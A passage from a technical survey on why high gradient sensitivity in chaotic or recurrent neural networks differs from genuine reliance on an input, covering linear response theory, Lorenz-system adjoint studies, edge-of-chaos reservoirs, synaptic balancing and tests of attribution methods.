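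High sensitivity does guarantee importance when the derivative exists everywhere and its size never falls below some positive c. Sobol' and Kucherenko also proved that the share is then at least c²/(12D). Such a derivative cannot change sign without passing through zero, so the function must keep rising or keep falling. The guarantee does not cover the tent map, because its slope jumps from 2 to −2 at the fold. Any chaotic system needs some folding of this kind to keep its activity bounded.

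The ranking can go wrong even without chaos. Sobol' and Kucherenko constructed a function of four inputs in which the first two have total shares of 0.289 each and the other two have 0.237 each. One term multiplies the first input by the fifth power of the second (both measured from one half), so the function is steep near the ends of the second input's range. The average squared derivatives are 1.22, 3.26, 1.0 and 1.0, so by this measure the second input seems more important than the other three together. On a smoother test function with 15 normally distributed inputs, the bound exceeded the true share by at most 26%.

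Engineers use such bounds for screening. Estimating variance shares directly takes many runs of a model, so they first compute the derivatives, which take less computation, and set aside the inputs whose bound is close to zero. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) extended the method from uniform and normal inputs to a broader class of distributions. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) notes that the usual inequality fails for some common distributions, such as heavy-tailed ones, and develops weighted versions, partly because the standard bound may be far too large to be useful.

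Interpretability researchers can use this screening too, but they should observe two of its conditions. First, the derivative has to be small on average over the whole range of the input. A small derivative at one point is no evidence of this, since a saturated unit can have zero gradient and still matter. The sentiment network in section 1 therefore does not contradict the theorem, because its derivatives for "I hate the movie" were small in one sentence, not over the range of words that could have stood there. Second, the bound concerns the variance of the output, whereas functional reliance concerns performance. If an input accounts for a small share of the output's variance, redrawing it rarely changes the output much, but even a small change can alter the classification where the margin is narrow.

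### Why single runs explode and averages need not

A squared derivative ignores sign. With signs included, the derivatives in the tent example nearly cancel, because almost exactly half of the segments slope upwards. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average derivative over all values of u between 0.3 and 0.4, with s fixed, is y at 0.4 minus y at 0.3, divided by 0.1. Since changing u can change y by at most 0.01, this average is at most 0.1 in size, although each derivative has size 10,486. If the runs become gradually sparser towards the edges of the range, the average is almost zero.

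Physicists reached the same contrast through a dispute about linear response theory. The theory predicts how the average behaviour of a system shifts in proportion to a small push, as electric current rises in proportion to voltage in Ohm's law. The standard derivation started from the equations of motion of the particles and kept only the terms proportional to the push. In 1971 Nico van Kampen objected that this cannot be right if the motion is chaotic. As *On the Fluctuation-Dissipation Relation in non-equilibrium and non-Hamiltonian systems* (2019) puts the objection in modern terms, the linear approximation for a single run lasts only for a time of about

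(1/λ) ln( L / |δ(0)| )

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, L the typical size of the system's fluctuations and δ(0) the initial perturbation. For the tent map and a perturbation of one ten-millionth, this comes to about 21 steps, and each further step requires a perturbation half as large. Van Kampen estimated that the motion of electrons in a conductor would respond linearly only to fields of up to about 10⁻¹⁸ volts per centimetre, according to *Microscopic chaos and transport in thermostated dynamical systems*. Ohm's law holds for fields enormously larger than that. Van Kampen did not doubt the law. The complaint was that the theory arrived at the right formulas by "a mathematical exercise", in words that *Fluctuation-Dissipation* (2008) quotes, and did not describe the mechanism.

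The usual answer is that van Kampen considered single trajectories, while measurable quantities are averages over an ensemble, a large group of runs with different starting states. Ryogo Kubo, one of the founders of the theory, argued that instability helps because it mixes the trajectories, which makes their distribution stable. *Steady-State Electrical Conduction in the Periodic Lorentz Gas* gives a rigorous example, using a model of particles that bounce off a regular array of fixed obstacles. Neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially, but the average current has a proven linear response.

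Van Kampen was still right about the derivation. *Response theory* (2020) calls the objections "fully justified" against anyone who linearises the microscopic equations. The mathematical difficulty is that letting the push shrink to zero before letting time go to infinity may give a different result from taking the two limits in the opposite order. *Miniatures on Open Quantum Systems* (2026) describes this exchange of limits as the hard problem of the theory, and adds that it isn't enough to show that the finite-time formula still makes sense at long times.

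David Ruelle proved that the exchange is legitimate for one class of chaotic systems. Let f be the rule that advances the system by one step, and let X(x) be a small push added at every step. Ruelle (2009), in *A review of linear response theory for general differentiable dynamical systems*, gives the resulting change in the long-run average of a quantity A as

sum over n = 0, 1, 2, … of the average of X(x) · ∇A(fⁿ(x))

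The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to x. Each term is the average effect, n steps later, of one push. The gradient at a single state x grows exponentially with n, but the average does not. Part of the push lies along directions in which differences shrink, and its effect dies out. For the part along directions in which differences grow, integration by parts moves the derivative from the later outcome to the distribution of present states. The effect then depends on whether the push makes some states more common, and whether those states still differ from the rest in A after n steps. Mixing makes that difference fade, so the terms shrink and the sum converges.

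The theorem requires the system to be uniformly hyperbolic. This means that at every state the directions split into some that grow and some that shrink, exponentially and at rates that never come close to zero anywhere. (A system in continuous time may have one neutral direction, along its own path.)

But a network can rely on an input even when its average response to that input vanishes. In the digit-comparison task, the network relies completely on u, yet its signed derivatives cancel as thoroughly as in the cue task. Sobol' and Kucherenko mention this weakness in the Morris method, an older screening measure that averaged signed effects and could give a value near zero for an influential input. Later users averaged absolute values, but in the tent example that brings back the misleading 10,486. Replacing u with a random draw and measuring performance distinguishes the network that relies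 on u from the one that does not, which neither average does.

### The Lorenz system and exploding gradient estimates

Lea, Allen and Haine (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic system*, compared derivatives from single runs with average responses. Climate modellers want to know how a long-term average would respond to a change in, for example, carbon dioxide. Because a full climate model required too much computation to run often enough, they used the Lorenz system of 1963, three equations based on a simplified model of fluid between a warm and a cold plate. They varied r, proportional to the temperature difference between the plates, and measured the time average of z, related to the heat flow.

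In long runs, the average of z rose almost linearly with r, with a slope of about 0.96. Lea and colleagues then computed the exact derivative of the same average by the adjoint method, which works backwards through a run as backpropagation does in a neural network.

| Length of run (model time) | Behaviour of the average of z | Derivative with respect to r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rises too slowly with r | Stable but too low |
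| 0.44 (about one orbit) | Rises smoothly with r | Roughly right, with errors of the order of 100% |
| 2.26 | Rises, with isolated spikes | Peaks near 10,000 in size |
| 131.36 | Nearly a straight line, slope about 0.96 | Of the order of 10¹⁰⁰ |

For the last row, the graph looks straight but consists of tiny, tightly packed wiggles, and the derivative measures the slope of whichever wiggle it lands on. The spikes in the 2.26-unit runs have the same cause. When r rose from 57 to 57.175, the average of z over one such run fell because the runs at the two values had separated. In longer runs the wiggles shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the run's length, but their slopes grew exponentially, at a rate that matched the Lyapunov exponent. The derivative therefore measured the system's instability and reflected almost nothing of the effect that Lea and colleagues wanted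 to know.

Averaging over an ensemble recovered much of that effect. Lea and colleagues cut the longest run into 299 segments of 0.44 time units, computed the derivative for each segment and averaged the results. Over much of the range of r, the average came within about 10% of the true slope, using the same amount of computation as the single useless derivative. With segments of 0.1 time units, the estimate was too low at every r, because a change in r takes time to affect z. Segments of 0.66 reduced the remaining bias but gave more scatter.

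A perturbation study can miss an effect by stopping too early. Lea and colleagues cite a 1986 study that ran an atmospheric model for ten days and found that doubling carbon dioxide warmed the air near the surface by 0.12 degrees. Models that included the ocean gave 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, because the ocean takes much longer than ten days to warm. Similarly, a network's response to an early word can be small at the next step and large by the end of the sentence.

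Lea and colleagues doubted that their ensemble of derivatives would be reliable in more complex systems, which may have several chaotic time scales and no single good segment length. They considered it safer to change the parameter by a finite amount and compare long runs. *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic ocean circulation model* later tested both methods, and its results support this preference. Both methods converged as the runs grew longer when the wind was weak and the model was not chaotic, but only the finite changes converged when the wind was strong and the model was chaotic.

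Machine learning has the same problem wherever a computer differentiates through many repeated steps. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz et al., 2021) reports it in recurrent networks, physics simulations and the training of learned optimisers (networks that adjust the weights of other networks), and traces it to the product of Jacobians described in section 2. As the number of steps grows, the loss averaged over random variation can remain smooth while the variance of its gradient estimates grows exponentially. Black-box estimates, which use only the outputs of perturbed runs, can then be more accurate.

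In the tent example, a researcher sampling derivatives of size 10,486 would need about a trillion samples to estimate the average derivative between 0.3 and 0.4 with a standard error of 0.01. Subtracting y at 0.3 from y at 0.4 and dividing by 0.1 gives the exact answer from two runs. Real networks have many inputs and offer no such shortcut, but if the output is bounded, the measured effect of a finite perturbation is bounded too. *Relaxation of finite perturbations* says that theory has answered van Kampen's objection, but that the objection still matters to anyone who estimates an average response numerically, because the average has to emerge from enormous individual responses of both signs.

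An exploding gradient does not by itself prove chaos, as the stable two-unit example in section 2 suggested. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of physics simulators that can compute their own derivatives, distinguishes four mechanisms that researchers tend to group together as "bad gradients". In one test, repeated collisions with walls amplified sensitivity, but the survey explicitly does not call the result chaos. It also reports that optimisation with correctly computed gradients can perform worse than methods that don't use gradients.

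### Signals in chaotic neural networks

Bruno Cessac and Jacques-Alexandre Sepulchre applied Ruelle's theory to neural networks. Cessac (2009), in *A view of Neural Networks as dynamical systems*, summarises the results. The network consists of units with S-shaped transfer functions and is in a chaotic state. An experimenter adds a weak signal to one unit, j, and wants to know what reaches another unit, i. In a single run this is impossible to predict for long, because the network amplifies part of the signal exponentially and then scrambles it. The average effect over the network's chaotic states is nevertheless proportional to the signal:

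average change in unit i at time t = sum over delays n and units j of χ_ij(n) × signal in unit j at time t − n − 1

The matrix χ(n) is the average of the product of n successive Jacobians. Along any one trajectory that product grows exponentially with n, but its average stays bounded, for the reason Ruelle gave. An experimenter measures χ by averaging over many runs, since perturbing one run gives only a single product.

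The averages contain information about the network that its wiring does not show. Each entry of χ sums over all paths from j to i, and each path's contribution depends on its weights and on how saturated its units are. In a small network in which every unit received four connections, Cessac and Sepulchre injected periodic signals and computed the average response at each frequency. Some units responded with sharp peaks, up to about 20 times the strength of the signal. Two units that received no direct connection from the stimulated unit still responded strongly at certain frequencies. The size of a peak was not directly related to the strength or sign of the connection. Correlations between the units' spontaneous activity showed fewer peaks, so observing the network without stimulating it would have missed some of these effects.

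An average response is much better evidence of influence than one large response. If the average response at i follows a signal at j, then j's signal makes a systematic difference to i, and an observer with enough runs could detect it there. Resampling a language model's reasoning text, which a later section covers, applies the same idea to generated text. But the network in this example had no task, so its peaks show where signals travel and cannot show reliance.

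### When the average response is not smooth either

Linear response can fail, and when it does, averaging over more runs does not help. Ruelle discusses the logistic map, which turns x into kx(1 − x). The map is chaotic for many values of k, but each of these has non-chaotic values arbitrarily close to it. A long-run average that changes with these switches between chaotic and non-chaotic behavior cannot be an ordinary differentiable function of k. Ruelle gives evidence, but not a proof, that the failure is mild and that noise would usually hide it. The tent map belongs to a related class with its own theory. The calculations above avoid this problem because they changed only the starting value u, not the map.

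The failure can also be obvious. In the Lorenz system, averages appear to jump near r = 24.74, where lasting chaos begins, and above r = 90, where the system switches in and out of regular cycles. *Negative and Nonlinear Response in an Exactly Solved Dynamical Model* describes a model of particle transport whose response to a push is fractal, with irregularities at every scale. For such a system, the measured sensitivity depends on the size of the perturbation, however small, so no single number describes it.

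Cessac gives two conditions for neural networks. Strictly, the network must be uniformly hyperbolic, and in practice none of its Lyapunov exponents should be close to zero. The response can also diverge at a bifurcation, where the network changes from one type of behaviour to another. These conditions are hard to meet in the networks of most interest here. At the edge of chaos, the largest exponent is about zero by definition, and the best-performing looped transformers in section 2 had exponents near zero. Large networks also have many exponents, and when these range from positive to negative, some are likely to be close to zero.

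In *Linear response for macroscopic observables in high-dimensional systems*, Wormell and Gottwald (2019) studied large collections of chaotic units that influence each other weakly through their common average. They found that this average can respond linearly even when the individual units do not, because in a large but finite system the units' chaos acts on the average as noise and smooths its response. Trained networks have strong and specific connections, so the result may not apply to them. Researchers can check by applying perturbations of several sizes to an ensemble and testing whether the average response grows in proportion to the perturbation.

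## Simulations of recurrent networks near the edge of chaos

Two inputs that require different answers may at first produce nearly the same activity, and the network then has to amplify the difference before a simple readout can distinguish them. If recurrent networks compute best when they amplify small differences, high sensitivity might at least indicate that a network processes its input well. Most tests of this idea concern the edge of chaos, where the largest Lyapunov exponent is about zero.

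Bertschinger and Natschläger reported the best-known evidence that recurrent networks compute best near the edge of chaos in *Real-Time Computation at the Edge of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2004). They fed a stream of bits into random networks of threshold units, which have only two states. The internal connections stayed fixed, and only a linear readout, a weighted sum of the units' states, learned the task. Researchers call such a network a reservoir. One task was to report whether the number of ones among three recent bits was odd. No weighted sum of the bits can do this, so the network has to combine them nonlinearly first. Only networks near the boundary between order and chaos did such tasks well. In a strongly ordered network, the trace of a bit fades before later bits can combine with it, while in a strongly chaotic one, differences left over from the distant past grow until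 they swamp the recent bits.

### Separating inputs without separating noise

Legenstein and Maass studied simulated circuits of spiking neurons in *Edge of Chaos and Prediction of Computational Performance for Neural Circuit Models* (2007). The edge of chaos predicted quite well which settings would perform best, but not how well the circuits would do at other settings. They therefore measured how well a circuit separates inputs that differ in meaning and how far it also separates inputs that differ only by noise, since raw separation mixes the two together.

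Both measures use the rank of a matrix, which is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For the first measure, the experimenter feeds m different inputs into the circuit, records the state of all units at a fixed time after each input, and writes these states as the m columns of a matrix. A high rank is good for this measure because, if the rank equals m, then for any list of m desired outputs some linear readout produces exactly that list.

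The second measure applies the same calculation to inputs that differ only in ways the readout should ignore. Here a low rank is good. If noisy versions of an input produce states that vary in only a few directions, a readout has few opportunities to fit the noise, and what it learns from some examples will hold for others. The predictor of performance is the first rank minus the second. These invented figures for three circuits of 100 units show why the subtraction matters:

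| Circuit | Rank for 100 different inputs | Rank for 100 noisy versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Near the edge | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Strongly chaotic | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The chaotic circuit would come first if circuits were judged only by raw separation. Its readout could fit any labels for the 100 training inputs, but it would fail on a new noisy copy of a training input, because the copy would lead to an unrelated state. Legenstein and Maass found that the difference between the ranks predicted performance across a range of settings, including those far from the edge of chaos.

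The subtraction serves the same purpose for a whole circuit as a matched control perturbation does for a single input. But the ranks describe what some linear readout could extract, and a particular trained readout may use only a small part of that information.

### Where the best regime lies

In other simulations, performance was best at a different point. Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias (2018), whose condition for chaos in driven networks appeared in section 2, also calculated how well a linear readout can recover past inputs from the network's present state. Recovery was best when small differences could grow locally but the network as a whole was not chaotic.

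Carroll (2020), in *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?*, gave two examples in which performance fell as the reservoir approached instability. In one, the reservoir's state no longer depended only on its input, so the same input could lead to different states. In the other, the reservoir was poorly matched to the problem. Carroll concluded that reservoirs sometimes work best at the edge, but not in general, and preferred the term "edge of stability" because many reservoirs become unstable there without becoming chaotic.

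The range of gains that keeps a network near the edge of chaos also varies. In *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025) replaced the usual normally distributed weights with heavy-tailed ones, so that a few connections were far stronger than the rest, as measurements of synapses in the brain suggest. Theory predicts that infinitely large networks with such weights are always chaotic, but in the simulated networks, which had 1,000 to 10,000 units, activity died out below a critical gain. Above that gain, the largest exponent rose much more slowly than in networks with normally distributed weights, so the heavy-tailed networks stayed near the edge of chaos over a wider range of gains.

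In exchange, their activity had fewer dimensions. Near the transition, fewer exponents were close to zero, and a network without other forms of memory can hold information for a long time only in the directions that have such exponents. Two networks can therefore have the same largest exponent near zero and differ greatly in how much they can remember. Xie and colleagues did not train their networks, so these results do not show how learning changes random wiring.

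### What training does to the exponents

Training can remove chaos. Engelken and colleagues trained a chaotic random network of 200 units to produce a sine wave. They used FORCE, an algorithm that adjusts a readout and feeds the readout's output back into the network. After training, the activity followed a single closed loop, and the largest Lyapunov exponent was zero, the value for a perturbation that only shifts the activity in time.

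Chaos may still have helped the network to learn. *Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance* (Vogt, Zheng and Shlizerman, 2022) cites earlier work in which FORCE training succeeds most consistently when the gain before training is between 1.2 and 1.5, where random networks are weakly chaotic. Amplification before training is therefore not evidence that the trained network amplifies perturbations during the task.

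The exponents also depend on the training algorithm. Engelken and colleagues trained networks of 500 units to respond to an input pulse with an oscillation of changing frequency, and compared FORCE with backpropagation through time and full-FORCE. Both of these alternatives adjust all the recurrent weights. Backpropagation through time follows the gradient of the error, while full-FORCE makes each unit match the activity of a corresponding unit in a teacher network. The largest exponent was most negative in the full-FORCE networks, so small differences died out fastest there. All three kinds of network had learned the same task, but an experimenter who nudged their hidden units would measure different sensitivities. The task alone therefore does not determine how sensitive the hidden units are.

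Within one algorithm, exponents sometimes track performance. Vogt and colleagues (2020) trained their *War and Peace* LSTMs with 60 random combinations of learning rate and dropout (the random silencing of units during training). Networks whose largest exponent was closer to zero made smaller errors. A plausible reason is that slowly fading differences let the network learn from characters further back, but the study did not verify this. For predicting human movements from motion-capture data, they expected the average of all exponents to be more informative than the largest, and the average did vary consistently with the error.

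The 2022 study examined this with many more networks, sorting them into an accurate and an inaccurate group and measuring how well various summaries of the exponents predicted a network's group. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of accurate networks that the method finds with the share of networks it labels accurate that really are. When half of the networks are accurate, random guessing scores about 0.5.

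| Task | Largest exponent | Average exponent | Learned summary of all exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a target signal | 0.504 | 0.705 | 0.724 |
| Predicting the next character | 0.859 | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 0.566 | 0.609 | 0.859 |

The largest exponent predicted performance well in only one of the three tasks. The learned summary also predicted performance well on the digits, but those networks came from eight different architectures, and no network of the simplest architecture was accurate. Some of the summary's success may therefore come from distinguishing architectures by their exponents.

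In the digit task, the learned summary scored 0.85 even when it used exponents measured before training. The untrained networks could not yet rely on any feature of a digit to recognise it. The exponents therefore help predict how well a network will learn, but this does not show that they predict which inputs it will use.

### Tasks that require sensitivity

Some tasks require an amplifying network. A network that has to imitate a chaotic system, such as the Lorenz equations from section 3, must be as sensitive to its starting state as that system. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2022), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, point out that a network that has learned such a system should have the same exponents as the system.

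They also proved that if a recurrent network settles into a stable fixed point or a repeating cycle, the error gradients used to train it stay bounded however long the sequence. If the network is chaotic, they grow without limit for almost every starting state. The proof covers LSTMs and other gated networks, so gates designed to control gradients do not prevent this growth. Gradients can also grow when the network's activity combines rhythms whose periods never line up, but more slowly than exponentially.

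To interrupt the growth, they replaced the network's state at regular intervals during training with one calculated from the real data, which cuts the product of Jacobians short. The best interval was close to the time a small difference takes to double, (ln 2)/λ. For temperature records from a weather station in Jena, where the exponent λ is about 0.016 per step, this is 43 steps. On the Lorenz system, an LSTM reproduced the shape of the motion well with an interval of 30 steps, but poorly with 5 or 200. Limiting the size of the gradients, the usual remedy, worked much worse.

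Whether a chaotic network relies on its starting state depends on how its performance is measured. Mikhaeil and colleagues judged their networks by how often the networks visited each region of the state space and by the frequencies in their output, because exact long-range forecasts mean little in a chaotic system. A different starting state would usually leave these long-run statistics unchanged, so by this measure the network does not rely on where it starts. If the task were to forecast the next ten steps, a wrong starting state would ruin the forecast, so the same network, with the same weights and derivatives, would rely heavily on its starting state.

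### Changing sensitivity without changing the function

The most direct evidence that internal sensitivity and reliance can differ is a method in *Synaptic balancing* (Stock, Harvey and colleagues, 2021) that provably changes one while preserving the other. The paper studies recurrent networks of rectified linear units, which output their summed input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Halving such a unit's input therefore halves its output.

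One can therefore choose any positive number c for a unit, divide all its incoming weights by c and multiply all its outgoing weights by c. The unit's activity becomes c times smaller, but its outgoing weights compensate exactly, so the rest of the network receives the same signals as before. Doing this to every unit, each with its own c, gives a family of networks that have different weights but produce the same output sequence for any given input sequence.

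They still react differently to noise inside the network. Stock and colleagues define sensitivity as the average squared size of the immediate change in the network's dynamics, divided by the variance of the small random noise that caused it. This equals the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, averaged over the states the network visits.

For example, two active units might have a weight of 5 in one direction, 0.05 in the other and no connections to themselves. In the continuous-time model, each unit's leak adds 1 to the sensitivity, which is therefore 25 + 0.0025 + 2, or about 27. Choosing c so that both weights become 0.5 lowers it to 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 = 2.5, about a tenth as much. No choice of c lowers it further, because c doesn't change the product of the two weights, and for a fixed product the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal.

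In larger networks, Stock and colleagues lower the sensitivity step by step. They score each connection by multiplying its squared weight by the average squared slope of the sending unit. If a unit's incoming connections have a higher total score than its outgoing ones, its incoming weights are made weaker and its outgoing weights stronger, and vice versa. If every unit in the network can reach every other, this process ends at the lowest sensitivity in the family, where the two totals are equal for every unit.

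The size of the reduction depends on how unbalanced the network was. If C is the total cost at the start and g lists each unit's incoming cost minus its outgoing cost, the total falls by at least

(sum of the squared entries of g) ÷ 8C

For the two units above, this guarantees that the cost falls by about 6.25, but it actually falls by 24.5. The guaranteed reduction is never more than a quarter of the starting cost. The cost also cannot fall below the value it would have if the two connections in each opposite pair had equal costs, as in the example. The published version of *Synaptic balancing* adds that the relative reduction gets smaller as the rank of the weight matrix rises, so large networks with complex wiring may improve only modestly.

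Stock and colleagues tested the method on trained networks of 256 units. The balanced and original networks performed identically without noise, as the proof requires. Noise in the hidden units made both perform worse, but the originals got worse faster. In the published version, Stock and colleagues caution that no theorem guarantees a more robust output, because the method minimises noise's effect on the hidden units, not on the output.

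Every network in the family gives the same output for every input, so replacing an input with one from another case raises the error by the same amount in all of them. They therefore have the same reliance on any given input. They also have the same Lyapunov exponents, because the rescaling multiplies differences by fixed factors, whose effect on the average growth rate disappears over a long run. In the two-unit example, sensitivity to internal noise changes tenfold while reliance and the exponents stay the same.

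The rescaling makes derivatives unreliable for ranking hidden units. With c = 1,000, a unit's activity becomes a thousand times smaller, and the derivative of the output with respect to that activity becomes a thousand times larger. Nudging every hidden unit by 0.01 would then make this unit look extremely important, although the network still computes the same function. Activation patching avoids the problem because the replacement value from another run shrinks by the same factor, so the output changes by the same amount as in the original network.

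Rescaling a unit's activity changes the effect of nudging it, even in the stable pair of units in section 2. If the units were exactly linear, making the second unit's activity ten times larger would reduce the connecting weight from 10 to 1. After two steps, a nudge to the second unit would then have about 4 times the effect of an equal nudge to the first, instead of 40 times.

Ordinary training limits this freedom somewhat, because many training procedures add a penalty for large weights. If training reached an exact minimum of the error plus such a penalty on the recurrent weights, each unit's incoming and outgoing penalties would be equal, since otherwise rescaling would lower the penalty without changing the error. Stock and colleagues found that networks trained with a penalty on squared weights came much closer to this balance than chance would predict. However, training stops before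 an exact minimum, and balance for one kind of penalty does not imply balance for another.

The method cannot separate sensitivity to an *input* from reliance on it, because the output responds to any change in the input in the same way throughout the family. Testing whether the two differ would require networks that vary in how much they amplify an input known to be irrelevant. The task in these experiments would suit such a test, because a context cue indicated which of two noisy signals the network should add up over time, and every trial therefore contained a signal it should ignore. But Stock and colleagues measured neither the Lyapunov exponents nor the reliance on the ignored signal. Engelken, Vogt and Mikhaeil, with their colleagues, measured exponents but did not test reliance on an irrelevant input. If instability inflates sensitivity, then across many networks trained on this task,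 the response to a small change in the ignored signal should rise with the exponent, while the harm from replacing that signal should stay near zero.

### Removing one unit from a chaotic reservoir

Amplification can remain a problem even when researchers measure lost performance. In *Driving Reservoir Models with Oscillations*, Vincent-Lamarre, Lajoie and Thivierge (2016) damaged reservoirs that had already learned their tasks. Slight fluctuations across the whole network did limited harm, but local damage, such as the failure of a single neuron or synapse, could drastically affect the output.

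A rough calculation shows why removing one unit can have such a large effect. In a random network of 1,000 units with a gain g of about 2, a fully active unit typically changes another unit's summed input by g/√N, or about 0.06. The exponent at this gain is about 0.116 per time constant, so a difference of 0.06 grows to about 1 within roughly 24 time constants. After that, the damaged network no longer follows the path that the readout was trained on. Removing almost any other unit would have much the same effect, because the most unstable direction is spread over many units.

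The lesion proves that the output depended on the unit, but not that the unit carried information the task needed, which is what people usually conclude. One check is to leave the unit in place and add a tiny amount of noise to it. If the noise ruins the output as thoroughly as removing the unit does, the harm comes from instability rather than from losing what the unit represented. Another check is to remove the unit and retrain the readout. If performance recovers, the remaining units already contained enough information for the task. Experimenters who silence parts of the brain during decisions face a similar problem, which a later section covers.

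Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues also built reservoirs that received input from a set of oscillators, which kept the activity on stable, repeatable paths. These networks withstood fairly large damage of both kinds. The harm from losing a unit thus depends on the stability of the network around it, as well as on the unit's own contribution.

### Chaos as a source of samples

The same divergence between runs can be harmless, or even necessary, when the task does not require one particular path. In *Chaotic Neural Dynamics Facilitate Probabilistic Computations through Sampling* (2024), Terada and Toyoizumi trained recurrent networks to combine uncertain sensory cues. The networks represented the answer as a probability distribution, with the activity at each moment serving as one sample from it. Learning produced chaotic activity that moved among the possible values and spent more time near the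 more likely ones. The networks needed no outside source of randomness, and they could still draw suitable samples when some or all of the cues were missing.

In such a network, a small perturbation to an arbitrary unit changes which sample comes next but may leave the distribution of samples unchanged. The network relies on variability, but not on the particular course it takes. Comparing two single runs therefore cannot distinguish a cue from an irrelevant hidden unit.

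Comparing ensembles of runs can show how much a network relies on each cue. Suppose that one cue has an error variance of 1 and another an error variance of 4, and that nothing else is known about the quantity to be estimated. The best estimate weights the cues by 0.8 and 0.2, and the resulting distribution has a variance of 0.8. If the network samples from this distribution, moving the first cue by one unit shifts the average sample by 0.8, and moving the second shifts it by 0.2, however chaotic the individual runs are. Measuring the smaller shift with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 640 independent samples with the cue in its original position and another 640 after moving it.

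## Tests of attribution methods where the right answer is known

Few of the simulations in section 4 tested which inputs a trained network relied on. In research on attribution methods, experimenters often know which feature a network uses. However, none of the experiments in this section measured a Lyapunov exponent, and most used feedforward classifiers of images or tables. The results are therefore evidence about sensitivity scores in general, not about chaos in particular.

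An attribution method gives scores for any network, even one that nobody understands. If the scores look strange, the method may have failed, or the network may use strange features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found that every empirical test they could think of could not distinguish these two possibilities from each other or from an effect of perturbing the data.

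A faithfulness test sets the right answer in advance. The experimenter builds data in which only certain features help with the task, trains a network on that data, and checks whether the attribution method gives those features the highest scores. The network may fail to learn the intended feature, so the experimenter also needs to check its behaviour, for example by measuring how much accuracy drops when that feature changes.

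### Reliance that gradients miss

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, the rectified linear function from section 4, turns negative numbers into zero, so f equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. The output is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, and x is responsible for the whole difference because it is the only input. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero. Researchers call this gradient saturation. It is compatible with the derivative bound in section 3, since the gradient is 1 between x = 0 and x = 1.

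Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance. The average gradient from 0 to 2 is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

Integrated Gradients also cancels amplification if its integral is computed exactly. In the tent-map example of section 3, the irrelevant input u would then get a score of at most 0.01, and the cue would get 2 if the baseline had the opposite cue. But in practice the method samples the gradient at 20 to 300 points, and the tent-map function has about a million segments. If 300 sampled slopes of size 10,486 have random signs, their average is typically about 600 in size. For a baseline 0.5 away from u, the estimated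 score would be off by about 300. Checking completeness takes little compute and would reveal the problem, because scores with errors this large will not add up to the difference in output.

In recurrent networks, gradients can miss early inputs. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trace this to the product of Jacobians between an input and the output. In an LSTM, the terms that pass through the weight matrices can fade with distance. Each step then multiplies the derivative by roughly the forget gate (a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state the network keeps) times other factors below 1. A forget gate of 0.9 alone would shrink the derivative to about 0.5% of its size over 50 steps.

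One test used sequences of random noise, each 100 steps long with 100 features per step. The researchers added 1 to every value in a known block of steps and features for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. When the block covered steps 30 to 70, a standard LSTM classified 98.6% of the sequences correctly, so it must have used the block. Yet the overlap between its saliency map and the sequence's values was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. An LSTM with a more direct path from each input to the output reached 0.124, which is still low, partly because the measure also counts the noise outside the block.

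When the block came in the first 30 steps, the standard LSTM's overlap was again 0.000, but its accuracy was only 53.4%, barely above guessing. The network had not learned to use the block, so the zero overlap was not a failure of the saliency map. The overlap alone would not distinguish this result from the earlier one.

Ismail and colleagues also trained LSTMs to tell from brain scans which task a person was performing. Each recording ended with a rest period, and networks trained on rest periods alone did no better than chance. Yet when the input values were ranked by the standard LSTM's gradients, more than 70% of the top tenth came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the standard LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the top tenth ranked by the modified LSTM's gradients lowered it by 6%. The standard LSTM's own gradients were thus a worse guide to what it relied on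 than the modified LSTM's gradients.

In a chaotic network, the same product of Jacobians would favour early inputs. Using the figures in section 2, an exponent of 0.1 would typically make the derivative for an input 50 steps back about 148 times that for an equally useful final input. Differences between gradients at different positions in a sequence therefore reflect both the inputs' usefulness and their amplification factors. Switching to another backpropagation method may not help. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that two popular alternatives, DeepLIFT and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), are equivalent to backpropagation with a modified gradient.

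### Gradients that change while decisions stay the same

Gradients can also suggest reliance where there is none. A classifier usually computes one score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class i = exp(fᵢ) ÷ sum over all classes j of exp(fⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The network's decisions also stay the same, but the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of g.

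Suppose a classifier has two logits, 2x₁ and 0, and someone adds 1,000x₂ to both. The gradient of the first logit is then 2 for x₁ and 1,000 for x₂. By that measure, x₂ matters 500 times as much as x₁, although it has no effect on any probability. This particular error is easy to avoid by differentiating the probabilities, or the difference between the two logits.

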